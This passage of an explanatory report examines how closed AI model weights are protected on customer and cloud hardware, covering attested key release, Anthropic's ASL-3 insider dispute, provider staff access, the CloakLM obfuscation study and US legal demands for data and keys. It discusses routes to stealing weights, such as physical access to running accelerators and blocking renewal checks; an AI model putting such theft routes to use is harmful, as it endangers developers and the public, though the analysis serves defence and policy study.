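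Giving the authority to the customer removes that risk but also most of the protection. The customer could approve a program of its own that extracts the weights, so the developer could rely only on the contract, as OpenAI probably does with Microsoft.

A cloud provider can run a key service competently, but many of these customers chose their own hardware to depend less on cloud providers. An independent company fits better when the developer and customer distrust each other, but it helps only if neither can give it orders alone. They could require both signatures to approve a new measurement, and a notice period before anyone disables the key. The developer would be less able to stop misuse quickly, and both would have to trust a company that intruders could attack and that might fail.

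The authority can also end the service by not approving a change to the customer's machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the authority to update the approved values after a change to the firmware, the host's operating system or the accelerator's driver, before it releases keys again. A bank that installs an urgent security patch to any of these therefore can't restart the model until the authority approves the change. NVIDIA also provides for an emergency stop to key release. It requires a record of who ordered the stop, why, what it affected and how the parties will approve recovery, but it does not list the customer's consent as a condition.

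Some sites, such as classified military networks, have no outside connection. The authority that releases the key must then be on the site too, so the developer cannot refuse the key remotely. NVIDIA advises customers at these sites to store in advance the reference data for checking its accelerators. NVIDIA (2025) states in its product terms that it collects a connected customer's IP address and the certificates that identify each accelerator.

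### What the customer keeps

In every version of this arrangement, the customer can switch the machine off, block its network connection and keep the hardware. NVIDIA acknowledges that the operator can also refuse to start the model, and that its design does not protect against any of these actions.

Switching the machine off mainly hurts the customer, but the customer can benefit from blocking the network. NVIDIA explains that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A customer that leaves the machine running can therefore keep using the model after the developer ends the contract and disables the key, as in the example of the 500 servers. The developer rented those servers and could shut them down itself. With a machine the customer runs, the developer would have to ask the customer to shut it down, because the customer can block any shutdown command sent over the network.

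The weights are at greater risk when the customer has the hardware. NVIDIA does not claim that its design withstands physical attacks. A cloud provider that attacked the chips in its own data centre would risk its whole business if anyone found out. But a ministry could attack a server on its own premises for years, with help from an intelligence agency, without anyone outside knowing.

The customer can also keep the encrypted weights after the contract ends, so the developer has to protect or destroy every copy of the data key for as long as the model is worth stealing.

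### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is an open format released in September 2026 by OPAQUE, a company that sells software for running AI in TEEs. It includes authorisation that expires, which would stop a customer from keeping a model running simply by blocking the network. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says the format "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

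The manifest is a signed file that accompanies the model. Siddique describes its contents in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

- an identifier for the exact weights
- the measurements of the software that may run them
- the evidence that the hardware must supply, which can include attestation by the accelerator
- the signatures of the "builder", meaning the developer, and of the "custodian", which runs the key service

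This list includes the customer's signature only if the customer is also the custodian. Choosing a custodian therefore raises the same problem as choosing NVIDIA's key-release authority. The key service must also be set in advance to follow a particular manifest. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, a customer could write and sign one approving the customer's own software, then present it.

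Siddique demonstrated the check with OPAQUE's public example by making two requests under the same manifest. One contained the approved measurement, and the service released the key. The other contained the measurement of modified software, which was not on the accepted list, and that was enough for the service to refuse. But the service would release the key to approved software even if it could export the weights, so someone has to review the software before the parties sign.

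After release, the software must renew its authorisation at a set interval, or stop answering users and erase the key. With an interval of 24 hours, a customer that blocked the network could keep using the model for a day at most. An outage at the key service that lasted longer than the interval would also stop the model, which is a new risk for the customer.

Expiry works only if the software has a reliable clock and erases the key. Siddique says that those who deploy the system must supply a suitable clock and connect the renewal to the program that serves the model. Because the customer controls the machine, the clock must be one that the customer cannot turn back. Siddique also warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

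OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than the design is meant to provide. Pogorelec says the key service and the model's software both run in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The demonstration loads no model and uses no TEE. Its suite has 91 tests at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), covering signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the record of which models derive from which. All 91 pass, which shows that the reference code follows its own rules on artificial inputs. None of them checks an accelerator's signatures. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification.

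OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. It says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. That would help others confirm that they have the code OPAQUE published, but it is not evidence that the code is secure. The format also cannot detect an attestation forged with a stolen signing key, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem.

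As of early December 2026, no independent security assessment of the format appears to be public, and no developer appears to have announced using it. The specification has not reached version 1.0. Renewal is a sound idea, and a developer could build it without OPAQUE.

### What Cohere, Google and others offer

Several developers now sell closed models in TEEs, but they do not all have the same aim.

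| Deployment | Where it runs | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault, encrypted version | Machines dedicated to one customer, which may be a cloud provider's | The user's data |
| Google's Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Dell servers on the customer's premises | Both, according to NVIDIA; Dell stresses the data |
| SpaceXAI's Grok, sold with Dell | The customer's premises, or partly elsewhere | Both |
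| Deepgram's voice models, with Fortanix | The premises of regulated customers | Both |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, added TEEs to Model Vault on 16 September 2026. It promises that neither its staff nor the cloud provider can read a customer's data. The weights are presumably inside the TEE too, which would keep them from the cloud provider, but Cohere does not advertise this. When a machine starts, Intel's attestation service checks the machine's measurements against values on file. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the system checks the hardware again for each request or only at start-up. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model, so auditors can confirm that it does not record or leak prompts.

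Google's offer is closer to the case of the bank. NVIDIA announced that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell's servers, and presented its TEE technology as a way to bring leading models into companies without exposing the model or the data. Dell identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models, and emphasises rules about where data may be stored and which country controls it. Neither company says in its announcement who can release or withdraw the key to Gemini's weights. For a ministry that wants independence from foreign suppliers, control of that key matters as much as where the data is.

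Announcements of "on-premises" models do not always mean that closed weights have moved to customers' machines. ServeTheHome lists OpenAI among the developers that would make their leading models available on premises through Dell. DataCentreNews UK describes only a connection between OpenAI's Codex and Dell's data platform, which need not involve delivering any weights. Reflection, also on the list, makes open models, whose weights are not secret. ServeTheHome also asked why Anthropic was missing. Anthropic's plan to let customers run Claude in their own data centres came later, through Amazon.

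NVIDIA has since introduced an arrangement that gives the developer more control. In Confidential Bare Metal, launched on 21 October 2026, a developer runs its own software directly on a dedicated server in another company's building (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). The design is meant to keep the owner of the building and hardware from reading the model, but NVIDIA notes that everyone still has to trust the administrators of whoever rents or operates the server. If a bank accepted this arrangement on its own premises, the developer would administer a server the bank owned. This would better protect the weights from the bank, but the developer's administrators might be able to read the bank's prompts.

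Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault. If its own staff administer the bare-metal servers, Cohere will need another barrier to keep its promise that even it cannot see customers' data.

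## Anthropic's security commitments and the staff of its cloud providers

A cloud provider has physical access to the servers it rents out. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the US nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could use that access to obtain the weights of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had promised to protect those weights from corporate espionage, so Habryka concluded that it was breaking its own policy. Anthropic disagreed, and the dispute came to depend on the meaning of "insider".

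### What Anthropic promised in 2025

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 it grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level, but could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

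The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers it had in mind:

| Covered by the promise | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop novel attacks |
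| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders compromised by a state |

Anthropic had added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders on 14 May, shortly before it released the model. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the risk much.

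This reasoning works only if a thief keeps the weights private. A single employee who published them would give everyone an unguarded model. The exclusion also weakens the promise about criminals, because they often break in by stealing an employee's login.

The standard also applied to models on other companies' systems. Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, access approval, code review by more than one person and protection against insider threats. It did not explain how it checked that they complied. Under Anthropic's own two-party rule, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This rule would not stop a data-centre technician who never used Anthropic's system. Anthropic's list of attack routes includes cloud providers only as companies that an attacker might compromise,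 and the physical attacks it describes are break-ins at offices and coercion of employees.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka had sent Anthropic a version of his argument a month or two earlier. He published it on 18 November 2025, the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. It has five steps:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its own cloud providers.
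2. Customers can use Claude in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, so there are probably copies of the weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a provider could send a team to one of those data centres and help it avoid the company's own supervision.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running server could obtain readable weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected from a group it had promised to protect against.

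Habryka supported the fourth step, the technical one, with the design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends protections that he said most data centres lacked. He took the guide's publication as a sign that Anthropic's own providers lacked them too. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic could have arranged some of the protections privately.

Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, but only about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high, because the theft would be a serious crime and Microsoft would lose much more by being caught than it could gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had committed fraud over its cars' emissions with less to gain.

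He also did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He had long thought its security promises were unrealistically ambitious, and he wanted people to know that they could not rely on a company to hold itself to such promises.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with support from their senior executives. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

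Clinton's two answers are consistent, but the second makes the first less reassuring. If ASL-3 did not cover the people Habryka was worried about, Anthropic could apply it at every provider and still have no protection against them.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve of it. Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic took "insider" to include another company's staff. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included them, when he had expected 50 to 100.

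Karnofsky replied that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the footnote referred instead to access to systems that process weights. He did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and believed that most people with such access worked at Anthropic.

Karnofsky's reading narrowed the exclusion, which meant that Anthropic had promised more. Under this reading, the attackers ASL-3 covered included partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded person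 as a security incident.

### The meaning of "insider"

The participants used three definitions of an insider. The table shows whether ASL-3 promised protection from different people at a cloud provider under each.

| Person at the provider | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders are people with access to systems that process weights | Insiders are people with authorised access to the weights |
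|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer authorised to handle the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Technician who can reach the servers but has no authorisation for the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Executive without authorisation who orders a theft | Yes | No, if the executive can get access to the servers | Yes |

The 2025 policy supports the first definition, Habryka's. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and in the changelog Anthropic justifies the exclusion by saying that few employees could steal the weights. Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of an insider includes contractors and suppliers with authorised access. Security specialists normally use the word this way, but a reader of this policy would not have guessed that this definition applied.

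Under the second definition, Anthropic had promised nothing about a cloud provider's unauthorised staff, so it could not have broken its commitment. Under the other two, whether it did depends on whether those staff could get the weights. Habryka's reading of the text was the better one, but he did not prove that the staff had such access.

Outsiders cannot settle this because they do not know who at each provider has authorised access, what Anthropic's contracts require or whether Anthropic inspects the machines. One person who defended Anthropic believed that Claude already ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), with keys released only as needed. This would be a substantial protection, but Anthropic did not confirm it in the exchange.

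### What the policy provides now

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The footnote is gone, and Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but does not say whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

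Anthropic's recommendations are stricter than ASL-3. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection even from leading states and from a developer's own chief executive. However, developers would not have to defend their weights against other companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves, so under such a regime Anthropic might not have to treat them as threats.

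*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, reports that ASL-3 still covers corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders. In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its weights become harder to defend as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven. It listed ten controls, including limits on the flow of data out of its systems and on where in the cloud weights may be stored. It removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version and did not say which six, so the public cannot tell whether any of them concern cloud providers.

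At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the full report. Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. An outside reviewer who read the full report could answer some of Habryka's questions about the cloud providers.

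The August report also describes misuse of access at another kind of partner. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to its models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic had relied on controls outside its own company, and the contractors got around them. The key let them send requests to the models but did not decrypt anything, and nobody accessed the weights.

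### Remote access by provider staff

Employees of a cloud provider could try to reach a customer's data by using administrative tools over the network or by physically handling the server. The providers have published much more about how they prevent network access than about how they prevent physical access.

AWS makes the strongest claim. It designed Nitro, the hardware and software that runs its virtual machines, so that no employee can log in to the underlying server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, which require authorisation and are logged. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

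NCC Group's review is good evidence about remote administration, but it covered the architecture, focusing on AWS's claims about its administrative interfaces. It could not establish that every server AWS has installed since then matches the design, and it did not test what someone with physical access to a server could do. AWS also writes the software that enforces the restrictions, so a determined group of its executives and engineers could in principle change it, although they would need help from many more people than a lone employee would.

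Nitro also protects the holder of the cloud account, and AWS operates the accounts used for Claude on Bedrock. Nitro can stop the staff who maintain the servers from looking inside a virtual machine, but it does not restrict the AWS team that installs and runs the software in that machine. Anthropic has to rely on Bedrock's own controls to restrict that team.

Google and Microsoft limit their staff mainly through approvals. Google requires that the software it runs in its data centres be reviewed and authorised, so that one engineer cannot install a program to read customers' data. Microsoft gives engineers temporary access for particular tasks. Its Customer Lockbox product lets customers approve or reject engineers' requests to see their data, but does not cover some emergencies or legal demands. Google's Access Approval has similar exceptions.

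These rules work best against an employee acting alone. In Habryka's scenario, the order comes from an executive, who may be able to pressure the people whose approval is required. Such a plan would still involve more people, any of whom could report it, and leave more records.

### Physical access to a running server

A rule against remote logins does not stop someone from physically opening the server. Data centres have guards, cameras and locked rooms for this reason, but the provider employs the guards and keeps the recordings, so the developer usually has to rely on the provider's account of who went in.

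The weights are readable in the accelerators' memory while the model runs. An accelerator's protected mode controls who may read that memory but does not encrypt its contents, according to *CloakLM*. The chip needs the weights for every token it produces, and decrypting them each time would make it too slow. Protected mode is therefore better at keeping out a remote administrator than someone who can attach equipment to the chip.

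*CloakLM* also suggests that most services leave protected mode off because it adds delays of roughly 10 to 20 percent. The delay is smaller in NVIDIA's best case. If this is the main obstacle, developers may use the mode more often as newer chips reduce the delay.

Habryka's fourth step is therefore plausible for an ordinary server. It would be harder with a leading model, because developers split such models across many accelerators, each holding only part of the weights. The team would need to reach every accelerator without interrupting the service in a way that Anthropic might notice. Nobody in the dispute offered evidence from the servers that run Claude.

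### Two security failures at Microsoft

Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he said he was not confident. Microsoft has had two well-documented failures, neither involving model weights, that bear on how far customers can trust a provider's controls.

In May and June 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 to confirm that users had logged in, so they could forge the confirmation. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business accounts too.

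The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included outside experts, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and it could not determine how the hackers had obtained this one. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed logs that only customers on more expensive plans received.

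An intruder who uses a signing key of this kind to pass as an authorised user may be able to get a KMS to decrypt data, though the key itself cannot decrypt anything. The case is evidence that a large provider can lose an important key without noticing, but not that Microsoft's staff can read a customer's memory, since the hackers came from outside Microsoft and took email.

The second failure involved people Microsoft had chosen to let in. On 15 July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers were not allowed direct access, so Microsoft used "digital escorts" in the United States with security clearances to enter commands for them. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful.

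Three days later, Microsoft said its teams in China would no longer support these systems. On 27 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern about a "breach of trust". He also announced an outside audit of the programme and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. He did not report that the engineers had stolen data.

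Microsoft's arrangement had the form of two-person control, with one person proposing each command and another entering it, but it gave little protection if the second person could not understand the command. The same problem could affect the approvals that Anthropic requires from its partners, and an audit that checked only whether someone had approved each request would miss it. However, the engineers worked on particular government systems under a special arrangement, and their access does not mean that they could have reached a developer's weights.

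### CloakLM's protection and cost

Developers could make data stolen from memory less useful rather than rely only on the provider to prevent access. *CloakLM* tests software for a developer that controls its own virtual machine but not the hardware around it. The paper considers attackers who are on neighbouring machines, who are on other accelerators in the same network, or who have physical access to the server. All of them can copy raw data but cannot see the serving software's record of where each part of the model is stored.

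That record is valuable because serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. CloakLM scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory and loads the layers in random order. It also fills spare capacity on the link between the main processor and the accelerator, which slows copying. The authorised software keeps a map of the real order, so the model's answers do not change.

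The researchers tested models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters on NVIDIA L40S accelerators and used a small image-recognition network for one of the attacks.

| Measure | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in continuous blocks of memory, 8-billion model | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Weights in continuous blocks of memory, 14-billion model | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Largest portion of a model rebuilt from copied memory in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | Less than 64 megabytes |
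| Accuracy of a small two-category classifier rebuilt from intercepted data | About 90% | About 50%, no better than chance |
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes | About 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

Most of the added delay came at start-up. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the 8-billion-parameter model, 16.1 for the 14-billion and 35.5 for the 30-billion, or a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 extra minutes to load, though the researchers tested nothing near that size. Rearranging the memory took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Once the model was running, they measured no added delay unless they rearranged the memory very often.

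These figures are weaker evidence of protection than they appear. The researchers simulated data interception in software instead of using physical equipment. They also aim to make rebuilding a model as expensive as training one from scratch, but they ran their rebuilding attack for only about eight hours. A company or government that wanted a leading model could spend months on it and look for methods designed to defeat CloakLM.

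CloakLM would also do little about the executive in Habryka's argument, because it depends on the server's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy. A cloud provider usually controls the hypervisor, and someone who took control of the hypervisor might be able to read CloakLM's map along with the weights. To keep the provider out, a developer would need to combine CloakLM with a TEE and release its keys only to software it had verified.

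## The US CLOUD Act: when a government demands data or keys

A court may order a cloud provider to use its access to customers' data, even if the provider never abuses that access. The US law that causes the most concern abroad is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators demand data that a company stores outside the United States. Whether it covers model weights depends on who holds them and for what purpose.

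### From a server in Ireland to the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. US investigators in a drug case had a warrant for a customer's account, but Microsoft refused to produce the emails. The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when communications companies must give customers' data to the authorities. In July 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft, becoming the first to hold that the 1986 law did not cover data kept abroad. The case had reached the Supreme Court by March 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act and left the court nothing to decide, as *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* recounts.

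Section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code now requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains how the department interprets this requirement.

- The rule applies to companies that let users send and receive communications, and to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. Email services, phone companies and cloud storage services qualify. A shop does not qualify just because it has a website.
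- A US court must have jurisdiction over the company. American companies are the easiest case, but a foreign company that does enough business in the United States may also qualify.
- Control matters, and ownership does not. A company controls data that it can freely produce from the United States, even if the data is on a machine elsewhere. If a foreign subsidiary has the data, the answer depends on how much control the parent has over it.

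A developer therefore cannot protect its weights by pointing out that it owns them and the cloud provider does not.

The department maintains that the Act gave investigators no new authority and only restored the usual reading of the law. Many other courts had disagreed with the 2016 ruling. But some providers had stopped handing over data stored abroad because of it, so the Act changed what investigators could get in practice.

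### The court order and the grounds for refusing it

Investigators normally need a warrant to read the contents of an account. To get one, they must swear to facts that give an independent judge probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a particular crime, and describe what they want. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* still lets them obtain some stored contents with a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notify the customer, but technology companies now generally insist on a warrant.

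Investigators with a warrant do not have to tell the customer. The provider may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it, and under Justice Department policy such a ban should generally last no more than a year. The customer cannot sue the provider for complying. Investigators can also tell a provider to preserve evidence for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for an order. A developer that deleted its weights from the cloud during that time might not know that the provider had kept a copy.

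A provider has few grounds for refusing a valid order. A judge can cancel or narrow the lesser kind of court order if the material is "unusually voluminous" or the work would be an undue burden, which might help a provider asked for many versions of a very large model. The CLOUD Act added a narrow procedure for conflicts with foreign law. The provider has 14 days to object, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to conclude one. A provider storing an American developer's weights in Stockholm could not use this procedure, because the developer is a US person.

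Where the procedure does not apply, the Justice Department expects courts to weigh the two countries' interests, as they did before the Act. It also advises prosecutors to request a business customer's data from the customer when that is practical and would not harm the investigation. Investigators who wanted a developer's weights would therefore probably ask the developer for them, unless they suspected the developer.

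### Whether the Act covers model weights

As of early December 2026, no order for model weights under the Act appears to be public, although courts often seal such orders. The publicly known warrants to AI companies were for other material. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes one that the Department of Homeland Security served on OpenAI for a user's data, and another that the FBI used to obtain a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok.

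The law is clearest for weights that a developer stores as a cloud customer. It covers material that a customer sends electronically and that the provider holds solely to store or process for that customer. It also covers material created by processing what the customer sent, which fits a model that a developer trained on rented machines. The statutory definition of "communication" is broader than the everyday sense and includes transfers of data of any kind, so a provider such as AWS would have difficulty arguing that weights are exempt when photographs are not.

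A partner's licensed copy fits the wording less well. Microsoft uses OpenAI's weights in its own products, so it does not hold them solely to store or process them for OpenAI. AWS runs the models on Bedrock for its own users. Investigators could argue that the weights are "other information pertaining to a customer", but that phrase fits a customer's private fine-tuned copy better than the base weights, which are the same for everyone who uses them.

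Investigators could still obtain a partner's copy with an ordinary search warrant or a grand jury subpoena, as they do with a company's own documents. Because a subpoena does not require probable cause, weights outside the Stored Communications Act might even be easier to obtain than weights covered by it.

The same ordinary powers apply to weights that a developer holds on its own machines. Lawyers have debated whether AI developers count as providers under the Act, and Pfefferkorn argues that they do. A panel of lawyers described by Perkins Coie, a US law firm, agreed that many chatbots probably qualify. The OpenAI warrant also cited the Stored Communications Act, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. This debate concerns users' prompts and the model's answers. A developer can be a provider to its users without being its own customer,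 so a ruling on prompts would not settle how the law treats its weights.

Investigators also need a criminal case in which the weights are evidence. If prosecutors accused an employee of stealing a model, for example, they might want the original to compare with a copy on the employee's computer. They could more easily learn how a model behaves by sending it prompts. The Act does not authorise the government to take a model to use it. The Justice Department says it does not use the Stored Communications Act to obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American ones. That assurance covers commercial espionage but does not address national security.

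### Lavabit's encryption keys

Investigators who receive an encrypted file may also demand the key, as they did in 2013 from Lavabit, a small American email company. *In Re* (Judge Agee, 2014), the appeals court's opinion, describes how the demand grew out of a much smaller request.

The FBI wanted to record when one Lavabit customer logged in and who they exchanged email with, but not what the messages said. Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its customers and its servers, so the FBI's recording device could not pick out that customer's data. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or earlier if he had time. The government wanted it immediately and had no way to check what Levison would provide. It obtained a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys under the Stored Communications Act.

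Lavabit used only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 customers. Levison objected that handing over the private keys would compromise everyone's communications. The trial judge accepted that the keys would make this possible, but thought the order reasonable because the government would collect only the suspect's data. Levison then gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny, largely illegible type. After the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, Levison supplied usable keys within two days and closed the company.

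The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014. According to Just Security, it did not decide the main legal question, whether the surveillance law behind the original order requires companies to disclose keys, because Lavabit had not properly raised the point before the trial judge. In its appeal brief, *In re*, the government argued that the Stored Communications Act warrant was also lawful. The case is therefore evidence that a court may enforce a demand for keys, but a weak precedent for the next company that objects.

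The case gives developers a reason to limit what each key can decrypt. If one wrapping key protects all of a developer's models, an order for that key exposes all of them, even if investigators need only one. Using a separate wrapping key for each model would limit the exposure to the model under investigation. The developer could also offer investigators a decrypted copy of that model, early enough that a judge sees no need to order it to hand over the key.

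### Microsoft's BitLocker recovery keys

In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a simpler demand, a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops that investigators believed held evidence of fraud in Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. The laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. Microsoft had copies of the keys in its cloud and handed them over, as Forbes first reported and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) recounts.

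Microsoft confirmed that it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. In many cases it cannot help because the user never backed up the key to Microsoft. The encryption is the same whether or not the user did, so Microsoft's ability to open the disk depends on whether it has a copy of the key.

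*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, notes that Microsoft says it does not give governments encryption keys for its Azure cloud or the ability to break Azure's encryption. But in the BitLocker case, Microsoft surrendered keys it was keeping for customers, and it had little basis for refusing a valid warrant. Developers should not assume that Microsoft never hands over keys.

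### What each party could hand over

Suppose a developer stores an encrypted 2-terabyte model with a cloud provider, investigators obtain a valid order for it, and a US court has jurisdiction over whichever company receives the order. The last column of the table lists help that investigators might seek beyond the files and keys already available to the company.

| Arrangement | Order to the cloud provider | Order to the developer | Order to an outside key holder | Further help investigators might seek |
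|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Readable weights | Readable weights | No such company | Little, because the provider can already decrypt |
| Customer-managed key or BYOK | The encrypted file, and readable weights if the provider can get round the customer's policy | Readable weights, and under BYOK the original key | No such company | The provider writes software to override the policy |
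| HYOK | The encrypted file and data key, or readable data if a server is using it | Readable weights | Use of the wrapping key, but no weights | The key holder answers the provider's request to unwrap the data key |
| Attested key release | The encrypted file | Readable weights, unless the only key is inside the TEE and the developer has no other copy | Use of the wrapping key, if it runs the KMS | Whoever controls the KMS approves a program that exports the weights |
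| Partner-run or licensed copy | Readable weights, if the provider is also the partner | Readable weights, from its own copy | Usually no such company | Little |

US investigators can almost always get an American developer's weights by serving an order on the developer, so elaborate key arrangements do little to keep the weights from them. These arrangements matter more when the developer is outside US jurisdiction, or when investigators want the weights without the developer's knowledge.

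An external key manager makes it harder to keep an order for stored weights secret, because the provider has to send the key manager a request to unwrap the data key. A developer that runs its own key manager will see the request and can refuse it. If another American company runs the key manager, investigators can serve that company with an order too, and a judge can forbid both companies from telling the developer. Neither arrangement prevents the provider from copying a data key that its machines are already using.

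Courts have not settled how much further help a company can be compelled to give. The Justice Department calls the CLOUD Act "encryption neutral", meaning that it creates no new power to make providers decrypt data, but does not stop them from doing so or limit investigators' powers under other laws. In the Lavabit case, investigators relied partly on a surveillance law that requires technical assistance. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never fully resolved the question.

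Lu argues that forcing cloud companies to write decryption tools would violate their constitutional right not to speak. Lu reasons that computer code can be speech, and that a company that built such a tool would contradict its own privacy promises. Other scholars reply that code is not protected speech if it only performs a function. Lu's argument is strongest against a general rule that would weaken encryption for every customer. An order about one developer's model would be narrower, and more like the order to Apple.

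The practical difference is whether the company already has a way to comply. Microsoft only had to look up the BitLocker keys. AWS's description of its systems suggests that it has no tool for overriding a customer's key policy. If so, investigators would have to ask a court to make AWS build one.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

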